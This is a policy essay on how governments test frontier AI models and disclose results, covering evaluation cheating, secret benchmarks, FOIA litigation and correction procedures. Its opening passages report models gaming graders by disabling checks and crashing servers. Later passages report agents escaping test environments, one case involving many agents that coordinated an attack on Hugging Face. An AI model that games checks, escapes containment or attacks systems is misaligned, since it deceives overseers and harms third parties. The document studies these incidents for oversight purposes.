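Models have cheated on evaluations in two ways. In solution contamination, the model looks up the answer instead of working it out. Some models searched the internet for walkthroughs of hacking challenges, and others looked up newer versions of the software they were supposed to repair. In grader gaming, the model gets a passing score from the automatic grader without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a program disabled the checks that would have exposed the fault.

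The known rates were mostly low. On two well-known benchmarks, cheating produced a successful solution in 0.1% to 0.3% of transcripts, depending on the type. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks models to exploit known software flaws, the rate was 4.8%, because models crashed the target server by flooding it instead of using the flaw. These are lower bounds, since the search tool may have missed cases.

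A cheating rate of 4.8% matters when scores are close, as some are in CAISI's published CVE-Bench results. Opus 4 scored 66.7% and GPT-5 scored 65.6%, so a little more cheating by one model could reverse their order. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 36.7%, about 29 points below GPT-5, and cheating at this rate couldn't close that gap. The 4.8% is for CAISI's transcripts as a whole, so a developer contesting a close result would need the rate for each model.

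Hamin and Edelman recommend that testers read transcripts with the help of AI tools, close loopholes, state the rules in the prompt and agree on what each benchmark allows. Testers who remove a cheating run from a score should still keep it in the record. A model that floods a server when asked to exploit a specific flaw has failed the test, but it has also shown that it will take down a machine to reach its goal, which a safety official would want to know.

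### The Zero Energy test

Shortcuts are harder to define in UK AISI's Zero Energy network, which has no intended solution because nobody planted a way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. But a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network.

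Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about what the model can do under those conditions. Its true success rate is at least 78% with 95% confidence. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The institute reasonably counted only completed runs, but testers who drop runs without explanation could hide failures. Readers who know about the twelfth run can count it as a failure, which still gives a success rate of 92%.

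The setup error is more serious because it affects the main claim. If the older GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, its failure on every attempt still shows how much the newer models had improved. But the test no longer fully shows whether the newer models could have broken in from the intended starting point. A few new runs with the error fixed would answer that, and they would cost little if each cost about as much as the fastest one.

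The institute disclosed the error, which let readers lower their confidence by a suitable amount. If OpenAI or a journalist had discovered it later, people would reasonably have doubted the rest of the paper too.

How much evidence officials need depends on what they want to do. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. The test easily supports such a warning, which is useful even if the head start helped. The same test would be poor evidence for ordering OpenAI to withdraw the public version, because the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards off.

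The evidence needed also depends on the type of claim. One clean success with a full transcript may be enough to show that a model *can* do something dangerous. Showing that it can't takes many runs, large budgets and testers who try hard to get its best performance. Claims that a safeguard works are also weak without many tests. CAISI's private test of cyber refusals has 30 requests, so a model that refused all of them might still comply with up to about one in ten similar requests.

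### Secret tests and the lesson from bank stress tests

Testers keep some tasks secret so that developers can't train models on the answers. PortBench, CAISI's hijacking test and its safeguard tests are all private. But this secrecy also prevents a developer from checking whether a task was broken or the marking was wrong, even if the score leads to a restriction.

American banks have fought over a similar problem. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests whether large banks could keep lending through a severe recession. It writes a scenario, such as a sharp rise in unemployment, and uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses. The result helps set how much capital the bank must hold, so an error can be expensive. Banking groups sued in December 2024, complaining that opaque models produced volatile results (Hintze, 2026).

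The case was on hold in 2025 while the Federal Reserve prepared to open up its stress-testing process. That October, Federal Reserve staff asked the board in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025) to publish the models for comment, including their equations, variables, assumptions and rationale. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, regretted that the board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

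There were two main objections. One, recorded in PwC's *Our Take* (2025), was that a public comment process could encourage banks to game the test. The other was delay. In February 2026 the board froze banks' capital buffers until 2027 so that the new ones could reflect public comments. Michael Barr, a member of the board, dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), arguing that the comment process was making the tests stagnate and that the frozen buffers were already out of date.

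The Federal Reserve's board adopted the changes to its stress tests on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Each year the public can comment on the scenarios and on significant changes to the models. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍) reports that from 2028 a bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two results, and that the central bank expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements. Barr cast the dissenting vote and warned that the reform would make banks less resilient. On 5 December the Chinese financial site 中财网 reported that the banking groups had decided to drop their lawsuit (*美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大*, 2026).

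All 32 banks passed the test in 2026. They may be healthy, or the test may be too easy, and the pass rate alone isn't enough to tell which. The same would be true of an AI test that every model passed.

AI testers have a stronger reason for secrecy than the central bank did. A bank that knows the equations in the central bank's models can shift towards assets that score well under them, but it still has to hold real capital. A developer that knows the answers can raise a model's score without changing its ability at all. Barr's worry about delay also applies more strongly to AI. A model first compromised UK AISI's small, weakly defended network in April 2026, and by December models had compromised its hardest one. If testers had to invite comments on every new task, many tasks would be obsolete before anyone used them.

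Testers can publish token budgets, scoring formulas and rules for excluding runs more safely than they can publish test answers. If these are public, a developer can check the arithmetic and dispute the method before a launch depends on it. Testers should still keep some details of the automatic marker private, since models already exploit weak markers.

Testers can also make the secret tasks partly checkable. Before a test, they could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the tasks and scoring code, a short string that changes if anyone alters the files. An outsider could then verify CAISI's statement that it chose its benchmarks in advance. Testers could also publish tasks they no longer use and let an independent reviewer with security clearance rerun a sample of the others. Both the tests and the threshold are classified in the NSA's assessments under Executive Order 14409, so such a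 reviewer may be the only realistic way to catch a mistake there.

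## Who is told the results

Test results can go to the developer, other government agencies, the legislature and the public. Officials can disclose three kinds of information: the rules of the process, the fact and outcome of a review, and the technical findings. American arguments about secrecy often fail to distinguish between them. A transcript in which a model writes working attack code may be too dangerous to publish, but that doesn't justify withholding the rules of a review from companies or leaving Congress to learn about reviews from newspapers.

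### The American record from May to September 2026

By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had removed the web page that announced its testing agreements of 5 May. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the link first showed an error message and later redirected to CAISI's site. News outlets had already reported the page's contents, so the deletion kept nothing secret, but it made what the government had said about the terms harder to check later.

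The instruction to stop publishing came about a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave it, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarises. CAISI was still expected to test models and work with other agencies, so the halt affected only what outsiders could learn.

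Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 30 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. In the letter, which appears in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Budd asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure products.

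CAISI was publishing again within weeks, at least about Chinese models. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July. Later that month, CAISI and UK AISI released a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". CAISI seems to have published nothing comparable about OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which it tested in June. In late 2024, by contrast, the American and British institutes published joint reports on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

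Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, complained in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August that CAISI's latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The administration had directed CAISI in its AI Action Plan to publish such findings "as appropriate". The omission probably began before the June instruction, because the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that spring had already left out political narratives. Khanna also asked why the department had removed the agreements page and why officials had blocked CAISI's reports, and he requested answers by 1 September.

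Neither letter seems to have received a public reply. Khanna is the committee's ranking member, its most senior minority-party member, so he can ask questions but cannot issue a subpoena alone. Both letters relied on press reports for the basic facts of the halt, which suggests the administration had not briefed even the legislators who follow AI most closely.

On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the voluntary testing framework was complete but would not disclose its contents or say who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Staff went over it with technology companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only companies taking part in the process would get the details.

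On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked President Trump to publish the framework. In a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, they accepted that the government may need to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security, but asked for the "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". A month later, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

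### Protect Democracy v. Office of the National Cyber Director

The main attempt to force disclosure began on 7 August, when the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project requested the records from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The Office of the National Cyber Director replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources for the search. Companies had gone over the framework with White House staff on 4 August.

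The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants, the criteria for access and the legal authority for the programme. It also covers GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July to coordinate fixes for software flaws. It does not ask for the classified benchmarks or the threshold for a covered frontier model.

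The first release, 132 pages from the White House science office, came in mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of it redacted. The legible parts showed that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The nonprofit then narrowed its request to four categories of records.

On 30 October the government refused to release anything in those categories. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), and withheld every page. An agency that does this in a lawsuit normally provides a Vaughn index, a list that describes each document and gives the legal ground for withholding it. The index lists:

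- the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government cites as its only record of the legal authority for the programme
- 28 messages to AI companies, totalling 46 pages, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release

The listed messages run from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6, to 17 September. OpenAI had described its part in choosing the first users as sharing their participation with the government. If the index is accurate, officials were clearing partners and telling the companies which ones had passed.

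Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on these claims by 6 November, and the court does not seem to have decided since then whether the government may keep the framework secret.

### What the Freedom of Information Act protects

FOIA lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The exemptions mostly permit secrecy rather than require it, so an agency can usually publish more than a court would make it release. Since 2016, an agency has also had to foresee some actual harm from disclosure before it can withhold a record, unless another law forbids the release. The government relies on four exemptions in this case.

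| Exemption | What it protects | What the government withheld under it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information | The framework and the partner messages |
| 3 | Information that another statute keeps secret | The framework and the partner messages |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information from outside government | The partner messages |
| 5 | Internal deliberations, presidential communications and legal advice | The framework and the draft order |

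Exemption 1 is normally the hardest to overcome because judges are reluctant to second-guess officials on national security. But claiming it here is awkward for the government, because a White House official suggested in August that the framework was unclassified. Protect Democracy quotes the official as saying that being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified the document later. The rules on classification allow this even after someone has requested a record, but only document by document and with a senior official's involvement. They also forbid officials to classify information to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

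A general warning about harm may not be enough for the court. In a 2025 case against the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the agency claimed in general terms that releasing its documents would reveal intelligence sources and methods. The judge held that such "conclusory statements" could not justify withholding them under Exemptions 1 and 3, according to a summary by the Justice Department (2025). The letter of 30 October similarly predicts "grave damage to national security", so the government will probably have to explain how releasing each part of a seven-page rulebook would cause that damage.

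For Exemption 3, the government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects threat data and defensive measures that companies share with officials. Unlike information about a flaw in a company's network, the framework fits that description badly, because it is a set of rules that the government wrote for companies. The Act may still fit any part of the framework that repeats something companies had supplied in confidence.

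A different statute could protect test results under the same exemption. If a testing agreement is a cooperative research and development agreement, the usual contract for joint work with a federal laboratory, officials may not disclose trade secrets that the company provides. For up to five years, they may also withhold results that would have been trade secrets if the company had produced them. A detailed account of an unreleased model's weaknesses could qualify, but the date testing began probably would not.

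Exemption 4 protects business information that a company keeps private and shares with the government, at least when the government has assured the company of confidentiality. The government says it drew the list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists. The exemption could plausibly cover the names, since companies often keep their customers' identities secret. It would not cover the criteria officials used to choose among them, because those criteria are the government's own.

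Exemption 5 gives the government its best argument for withholding the draft order, which includes discussion with its lawyers, and a weaker one for withholding the framework. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat papers as internal when an agency had exchanged them with outsiders who were pursuing their own interests. AI companies that want favourable terms look like such outsiders. The exemption for deliberations also does not cover the rules an agency applies, which courts call its "working law", so the government's argument is weaker if the framework is finished. The White House announced that it was, but Forlini (2026) reported that companies reviewed a "current draft" on 4 August.

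The government can avoid some of these problems by relying on the privilege for presidential communications, which gives broader protection. In *America First Legal Foundation v. U.S. Department of Agriculture*, Howell (2023) let fourteen agencies use this privilege to withhold plans they had sent to the White House under an executive order on voting. Unlike the framework, which went to companies for use, those plans went to the president's advisers for consideration. A 2013 case about a presidential directive on foreign aid may be a closer comparison. The judge in that case ordered disclosure because the White House had circulated the directive widely as policy instead of keeping it among close advisers.

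Even if an exemption covers part of a document, the agency has to release whatever it can reasonably separate. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado has described the test as whether the remaining text is "inextricably intertwined" with the exempt part. The government claims this is true of all 60 pages. A judge can read the pages privately to check, which would not take long.

But FOIA is slow even when a requester wins. A simple request to the Education Department took 171 days on average in 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. Five consecutive 30-day reviews would fit in that time. Models go out of date within months, so letting people request documents is a poor substitute for requiring their publication.

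### What the British institute publishes

UK AISI has no statutory duty to publish its results, but since June 2026 it has told the public much more about leading American models than CAISI has. In February 2024, UK AISI promised to publish some of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security information. Its first large set, published that May, covered five leading models identified only by colour names, so readers learned how easy the models were to jailbreak but not which company had made each one.

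The institute has since become more willing to name models. In its December report, it named GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra and admitted the setup error. It also reported the unsanctioned actions of AI agents in its own July tests, which embarrassed the testers as much as the developers. It does not publish the attack methods. Developers are often the first to disclose weaknesses in their safeguards, in documents that credit the institute but that the developers word themselves.

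The main weakness of the British practice is that the institute chooses what to report. It does not publish a complete list of its tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether the named results are typical or the institute has left out the most worrying ones. A minister who disliked a finding could probably keep it private without breaking any law.

Under British freedom-of-information law, the general exemption for national security applies only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the interest in disclosure, and an independent commissioner can review that judgement. The American exemption for classified information requires no such weighing. But British law gives absolute protection to material from the intelligence agencies, and ministers can certify that an exemption is needed, so a requester would still struggle to obtain the details of a test that used secret weapons data.

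### Misuse and the willingness to share

Officials have a good reason to withhold some technical findings. A working jailbreak is useful to anyone who reads it, and a less capable model or a person could use the transcript of a successful network attack to repeat it. Criminals can use even a score to choose a model, and a foreign intelligence service may use an unreleased model's score to decide which company's weights are worth stealing.

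The risk falls quickly, though, as the information becomes more general. The July assessment reported that Kimi K3 would attempt cyberattacks but did not explain how to carry one out. The government evidently judged this worth the risk of publishing, only weeks after it had told CAISI to stop. The danger of misuse is therefore a much better reason for editing reports and delaying some of them than for a general halt. It also does not explain why officials removed the agreements page, and it would justify withholding the whole framework only if all seven pages contained sensitive details.

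The need to keep companies willing to share is a stronger argument for confidentiality in the United States, because the government cannot compel them to take part. A developer might stop giving evaluators versions of its models without safeguards if news of what those models did could quickly reach investors.

British experience suggests that companies tolerate more publicity than this argument assumes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have continued to give UK AISI early access while it publishes results about named models. In June 2026, shortly before the halt, OpenAI even called for CAISI to be strengthened. But companies that accept capability results about their named models may still withdraw if testers publish every weakness they find. A report that a model is extremely good at hacking is alarming but also advertises the model's ability, whereas a report that its safeguards fail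 has no such benefit. These concerns do not apply to publishing the framework, which is not any company's secret.

### Errors, unequal knowledge and warnings

The best argument for publishing findings is that outsiders can catch mistakes. Readers of the GLM-5.2 report can question its token budget or compare its scores with their own. If a minister delays a launch because of a private briefing, outsiders have no way to check the findings behind that decision.

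People can learn a lot from a detailed public account, as they did after the Hugging Face break-in. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts. According to Protect Democracy, the two groups found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on a message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Other laboratories could use these accounts to check their own test environments, but they could not find out whether the government's framework tested for the same failure.

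Secrecy also gives some companies and investors better information than others. Large developers that have read the framework can plan training and launches around it, while smaller ones have to guess, which is why Stan calls the secret framework an advantage for incumbents. According to the complaint, two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and anyone who knew that a review was going badly would know something that buyers did not.

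Users need warnings most when a model is already available. In August, weeks after the joint assessment, Kimi K3 escaped a test environment and reached the open internet, according to a researcher quoted in Khanna's letter. The July assessment had not predicted the escape, but it gave careful users a reason to isolate the model before letting it run code. A report delayed a year by negotiation over its wording would have come too late to help them.

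Preparing a public version of a report takes staff time, and a testing centre with few experts may have to choose between reporting on the last model and testing the next one. Publishing every preliminary result would also spread errors, since testers often find problems with a test setup only after looking at the transcripts. These are reasons to publish short reports of finished work.

### Public outcomes and protected details

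A middle position is to publish the rules and outcomes of testing while withholding the dangerous details. The coalition letter and the lawsuit both point towards it, since neither demands everything. Applied to all four audiences, it might look like this:

| Audience | Rules of the process | Fact and outcome of a review | Technical findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Before it submits a model | Immediately | In full, except for secret test questions and intelligence sources |
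| Other agencies | In full | If they have a role in the decision or the response | The parts they need, such as a software flaw for CISA to help fix |
| Legislature | In full, with any classified annex | For every review | In a classified briefing |
| Public | All except classified thresholds and test content | After the decision, with annual totals | A summary, with dangerous details removed |

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign takeovers for national security risks, already works partly this way. The law keeps companies' filings confidential, but the committee publishes annual figures on how many cases it received and investigated, and how many were withdrawn. For 2023 it reported 233 full notices and 128 investigations. Readers can see whether reviews are becoming more common or more demanding without learning any company's secrets.

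For AI, the annual figures could cover the number of reviews, the risks examined, the median and longest review times, and the outcomes. They should include models that developers withdrew, because a company that gives up after private pressure would otherwise be missing from the record. CAISI has done enough evaluations for the totals to be useful. But only a few companies build frontier models, so a table showing one delay in a year would often identify the company. Officials could combine small categories, although a delay of any length is usually hard to hide from customers.

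Annual totals also come too late to warn anyone. A short notice after each decision could give the model's name, the dates of the review, the outcome and any law that officials relied on. If a model were already in use and posed a serious danger, the notice would have to come sooner.

Findings about safeguards need their own disclosure timetable. Security researchers often give a software maker about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and testers could do the same with a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks cannot be fully repaired, so when the deadline passes, testers should describe the weakness without automatically publishing the method. A capability cannot be patched, so the useful warning is to the people who run the networks it could be used to attack.

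Congress would have to write these exceptions carefully, because a company could argue that H.R. 9363's ban on publishing its information without consent covers the test result, or the fact that it submitted a model at all. If the law stated that the existence, dates and outcome of a review are government information, the company could not veto their publication, and its weights and training methods would still be protected.

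If the officials who ran the review alone decide which details are too dangerous to publish, they can hide a mistake by calling it sensitive. To make this harder, they could record a reason for each deletion and set a date to reconsider it, and a legislative committee could compare the public summary with the full report.

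## Notice, reply and correction

Before a government publishes a damaging test result, it can show the result to the developer and consider the reply. It can also correct mistakes after publication. Hearing from the developer first is usually more useful, because customers may act on a report within days, while an agency can take months to reconsider it.

Suppose a government centre tests whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the emails they read. It reports that agents built on one company's model obeyed in 48 of 100 tests. Three days later, a hospital group cancels a $4 million contract with the company. But the testers had left out the safety instructions that the company supplies with the model. With them, the agents would have obeyed in only 12 of the tests. The company could spot the mistake within two days of seeing the test settings, so the centre could correct the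 result before publication if it shared the settings early enough.

### Adverse publicity

American food regulators made a similar mistake in 1971. On 29 October, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned the public that a brand of Stokely-Van Camp green beans might contain botulin, a deadly toxin, after a Marine captain and his son fell ill. *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies* (Gellhorn, 1973) reports that only the son had tested positive, and that antibiotics he had taken for a cold had caused the result. The FDA withdrew the warning, but company officials said it had already cost them millions of dollars. The FDA's commissioner, Charles Edwards, argued that in life-or-death cases "the decision always must be made in favor of consumer protection".

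Ernest Gellhorn, a law professor, had interviewed agency staff and the targets of their announcements. Two other food scares in the study show how much the scope of a warning matters. In July 1971 a man died after eating Bon Vivant vichyssoise. The FDA recalled 6,444 cans and then everything the company made, and Bon Vivant filed for bankruptcy within a month. Only five cans turned out to contain botulin. When Campbell found botulin in its chicken-vegetable soup that August, the FDA limited the recall to the suspect products and praised the company's cooperation, and Campbell's reputation suffered little. Gellhorn accepted the FDA's explanation that Campbell had reliable production records and Bon Vivant did not. A testing centre that names the exact model version and settings can likewise keep a warning from spreading to a company's other products.

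Gellhorn wanted agencies to ask four questions before they named anyone: whether the public needs the publicity, whether something less harmful would work, how reliable the information is, and how much undeserved harm the publicity could do. Gellhorn also wanted all statements to come from one office, because most of the legitimate grievances in the study came from staff members' off-the-cuff answers to reporters.

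The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, based its recommendation *Adverse Agency Publicity* (1973) on the study. Under the recommendation, agencies should keep their announcements factual, avoid disparaging language and take reasonable precautions to ensure accuracy. If an announcement proves wrong, they should publish a correction in the same manner as the original, or as close to it as they can. An agency may warn people immediately if waiting would put their health or safety at significant risk.

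The recommendation is not binding, and nearly forty years later most agencies still had no such standards. It also would not have entitled the developer in the example to advance notice, which is only for parties to an agency proceeding, such as a company facing charges. A company does not become a party just because the government tests its model.

### Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act

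Congress went further for consumer products. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates goods such as toys and cots, must follow section 6(b) of its founding statute before it names a manufacturer. The procedure, set out in the U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information*, has six steps:

1. At least 15 days before publication, the commission sends the manufacturer a summary of the information, if the public could readily work out who made the product.
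2. The manufacturer comments. If it asks, the commission must publish its comments, or a summary of them, alongside the information.
3. The commission takes "reasonable steps" to make sure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair and serves the purposes of the law.
4. If the manufacturer still says a document is inaccurate and the commission disagrees, the commission gives at least five days' notice that it will publish anyway.
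5. The manufacturer may ask a federal court to block publication. The court can do so if the commission has not taken the reasonable steps.
6. If the commission finds that it has published something inaccurate or misleading that reflects badly on a product or company, it must take reasonable steps to publish a retraction in an equivalent manner.

The commission can shorten both notice periods by publishing a finding that public health and safety requires shorter notice. The steps before publication do not apply if the commission has gone to court over an imminently hazardous product or has reasonable cause to believe that a product breaks a safety rule.

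The duties also cover individual commissioners and staff members speaking officially, so a chairman could not avoid them by giving an interview. According to CPSC's *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act*, the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the duties cover documents released under the Freedom of Information Act as well. The agency's rules (CPSC, 1983) require it to give written reasons when it decides on a retraction request.

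If a similar law covered AI tests, the developer in the example would receive a summary 15 days before publication. If the summary gave only the score of 48, the developer could protest but not explain what had gone wrong. If the centre attached the settings and some transcripts, the developer could point out the missing safety instructions on the second day. The testers could then rerun the test and publish the correct score of 12, so the hospital group would never see the wrong one.

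If the testers refused to rerun the test, a court would ask whether they had taken reasonable steps. A judge could answer that more easily than whether 48 is the right score. Ignoring proof of a missing settings file would be hard to defend. If the centre had already published its report under the emergency exception, it would owe the developer an equally prominent retraction.

### The Information Quality Act at NIST

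Section 6(b) does not apply to NIST, which houses CAISI. NIST follows the Information Quality Act, a short provision in a spending law from 2000. The Act required the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write quality guidelines for federal agencies, and each agency then had to give affected people a way to get its published information corrected.

NIST's guidelines allow anyone who uses, benefits from or is harmed by its information to request a correction. In the example, this includes the hospital group as well as the developer. The request must identify the information, explain how it affects the requester and show why it fails the quality standards. The requester has the burden of proof, which is hard to meet if the test questions and transcripts are secret.

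A request for correction goes first to the chief of the NIST division that published the information, who decides it and is likely to manage the people who made any mistake. NIST tries to reply within 60 days and needs the requester's agreement to take more than 120. A requester who loses has 30 days to appeal to the associate director for laboratory programs. Nobody who worked on the first decision may take part in the appeal, and neither stage includes a hearing.

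If the developer files its request five days after publication, the dispute could run like this, counting from the day of publication:

| Step | At NIST's usual speed | If everyone uses all the time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | Day 65 | Day 125 |
| Appeal filed | Day 65 | Day 155 |
| Appeal decided | Day 125 | Day 215 or later |

The hospital group cancelled on day 3. Even at the usual speed, the developer could wait four months for a final answer, and by then it might have replaced the model.

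The request could also fail before anyone looked at the settings, because NIST's guidelines exclude press releases, information shared only within government, and technical reports and findings by its staff that count as research. The developer could not use the guidelines to challenge a private briefing to the Commerce Department, or a politician's exaggerated quotation in a press release, which may do more damage than the report. It is unclear whether CAISI's assessments count as research, but they officially compare commercial products, which is a good reason to treat them as covered by the guidelines.

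One recent dispute concerned a benchmark in a March 2025 NIST report comparing encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. Bernstein (2025), in *Classic McEliece*, complained on a public mailing list that the report's cost figure for one of these methods was four times too high, and asked for a correction. A formal request followed on 7 May, on the grounds that the figure came from an old version of the software.

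NIST took 89 days to refuse the request. NIST (2025) said that the report was a research communication and therefore outside the guidelines. It added that it had copied the figure accurately from a public source, that it was confident the figure reflected the right version, and that Bernstein had challenged only one of 48 data points from that source. In *Appeal under Section 515 of Public Law 106-554* (2025), Bernstein replied that NIST had published the speeds of a different, third-party algorithm, and that re-measuring the right one would be straightforward. An entirely new group of reviewers rejected the appeal, and NIST blamed a 43-day government shutdown for their late decision.

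NIST may have been right that a better figure would not have changed its conclusions. But it did not report a new measurement in its letter of refusal, which would have been the most convincing answer. A developer that says testers ran the wrong version of its model could get the same kind of reply, one that defends the published figure without anyone having rerun the test.

Stricter rules apply to "influential" scientific information, which normally needs peer review before publication and enough detail about data and methods for qualified outsiders to reproduce the results. NIST does not expect to publish any because it is not a regulator, but that assumption no longer fits its AI work. OMB counts information as influential if it is a principal basis for a federal decision. A CAISI finding would meet that definition if the Commerce Department relied on it to restrict a model.

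Under changes that NIST (2019) describes, agencies should show OMB their draft replies before sending them to the requester. This can make replies more consistent, but it also gives the White House a chance to influence the answer when a result is politically sensitive.

Few people used the procedure at first. Federal agencies received only about 35 substantive requests in 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). Fears that companies would overwhelm the agencies with complaints were exaggerated, at least in that year, but the low number may also mean that companies didn't think it was worth making a request.

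### Maxwellisation

British public bodies often show criticism to the person concerned before they publish it. Lawyers call this Maxwellisation, after the publisher Robert Maxwell, who went to court in the 1970s over criticism in a public report (Mondaq's *Treasury Committee Review of Maxwellisation*).

The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) says that people must have "a fair opportunity to respond to criticism" before it appears in a public report, if it may harm their interests, including career or reputation. This is the central rule of the practice, which the barrister Andrew Green reviewed for the parliamentary committee in 2016 and explained to its members in 2018. Green thought the rule applied to public reports in general, so it probably covers a critical report by UK AISI too.

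The rule does not require officials to send everyone a draft. If people had a fair chance to answer the substance of a criticism while officials were gathering evidence, they do not need another. Green thought that inquiries often promised a full round of replies out of excessive caution and that 21 days was enough for most replies.

In the example, British testers could send the developer the preliminary score and settings while the test equipment was still running. The developer would point out the missing instructions, and the testers could fix the mistake that week. If the testers waited until the draft was finished, the developer might get up to three weeks to reply, and the testers would have to set everything up again. Once a wrong score is public, the British rule is less useful than section 6(b), because it does not specifically require anyone to publish a retraction.

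Green's review took evidence from 12 report authors who had shown criticism to its subjects, and 10 of them found the process generally helpful, partly because it let them correct factual errors. Green's colleague Fraser Campbell pointed out that accuracy serves the public as well as the person criticised.

The best-known failure is the report on HBOS, a British bank that collapsed in 2008. Replies delayed the report by 14 months. By July 2015, 35 people and their lawyers had made 1,425 comments, according to Allen & Overy's *Maxwellisation*. Green suspected that the delay began when the regulators showed people extracts from the draft without the documents behind them. The regulators then had to release 71 documents as people asked for them. AI testers who send out only a score can expect the same slow argument over settings and transcripts.

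Formal inquiries under British statute must follow stricter rules on warning letters. Robert Francis said that complying with them added about six months to his inquiry into failures at a hospital trust. Green wanted to abolish these rules, while others quoted by Ireton consider compulsory letters essential to fairness. They disagree about how rigid the procedure should be, but hardly anyone argues that officials should publish serious criticism without asking for a reply.

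### Notice and corrections at CAISI and UK AISI

Neither testing institute seems to have published a rule giving developers a fixed time to comment on a draft. In practice, a company that gives either institute access to its unreleased model usually talks to the testers and has some chance to explain a strange result. OpenAI's staff did this in Washington during the review of GPT-5.6. A foreign company whose model CAISI downloads has no agreement with the testers and may first hear about the result from the news.

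CAISI lists its own tests and Z.ai's published results as the two sources for its GLM-5.2 report. It lists no comments from Z.ai on the draft. The summary was released on 17 July, nine days after the date on the report (NIST, 2026), so CAISI would have had time to ask for comments.

CAISI checked its setup against Z.ai's own benchmark scores, which is a good way to catch a badly installed model without contacting the developer. But this check would not have caught the mistake in the example, because a model without its safety instructions can still do mathematics well.

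American and British officials may not want to tell a Chinese company what they test for, which is an argument for treating foreign developers differently. But a notice can include the score, the model version and the settings without revealing the secret test questions. Buyers in other countries would also have more reason to trust CAISI's findings about Chinese models if the developers had been able to object.

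Neither institute seems to have announced a correction to a published model evaluation. NIST's list of news from the American centre includes no such announcement. This is weak evidence that the reports contain no errors, because a centre can change a web page without telling anyone, and a developer that found a mistake would not know where to report it. The British institute admitted a setup error in the Zero Energy test in its original report. A public log of changes, with the date and reason for each, would make later corrections visible too.

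### Delay and obstruction

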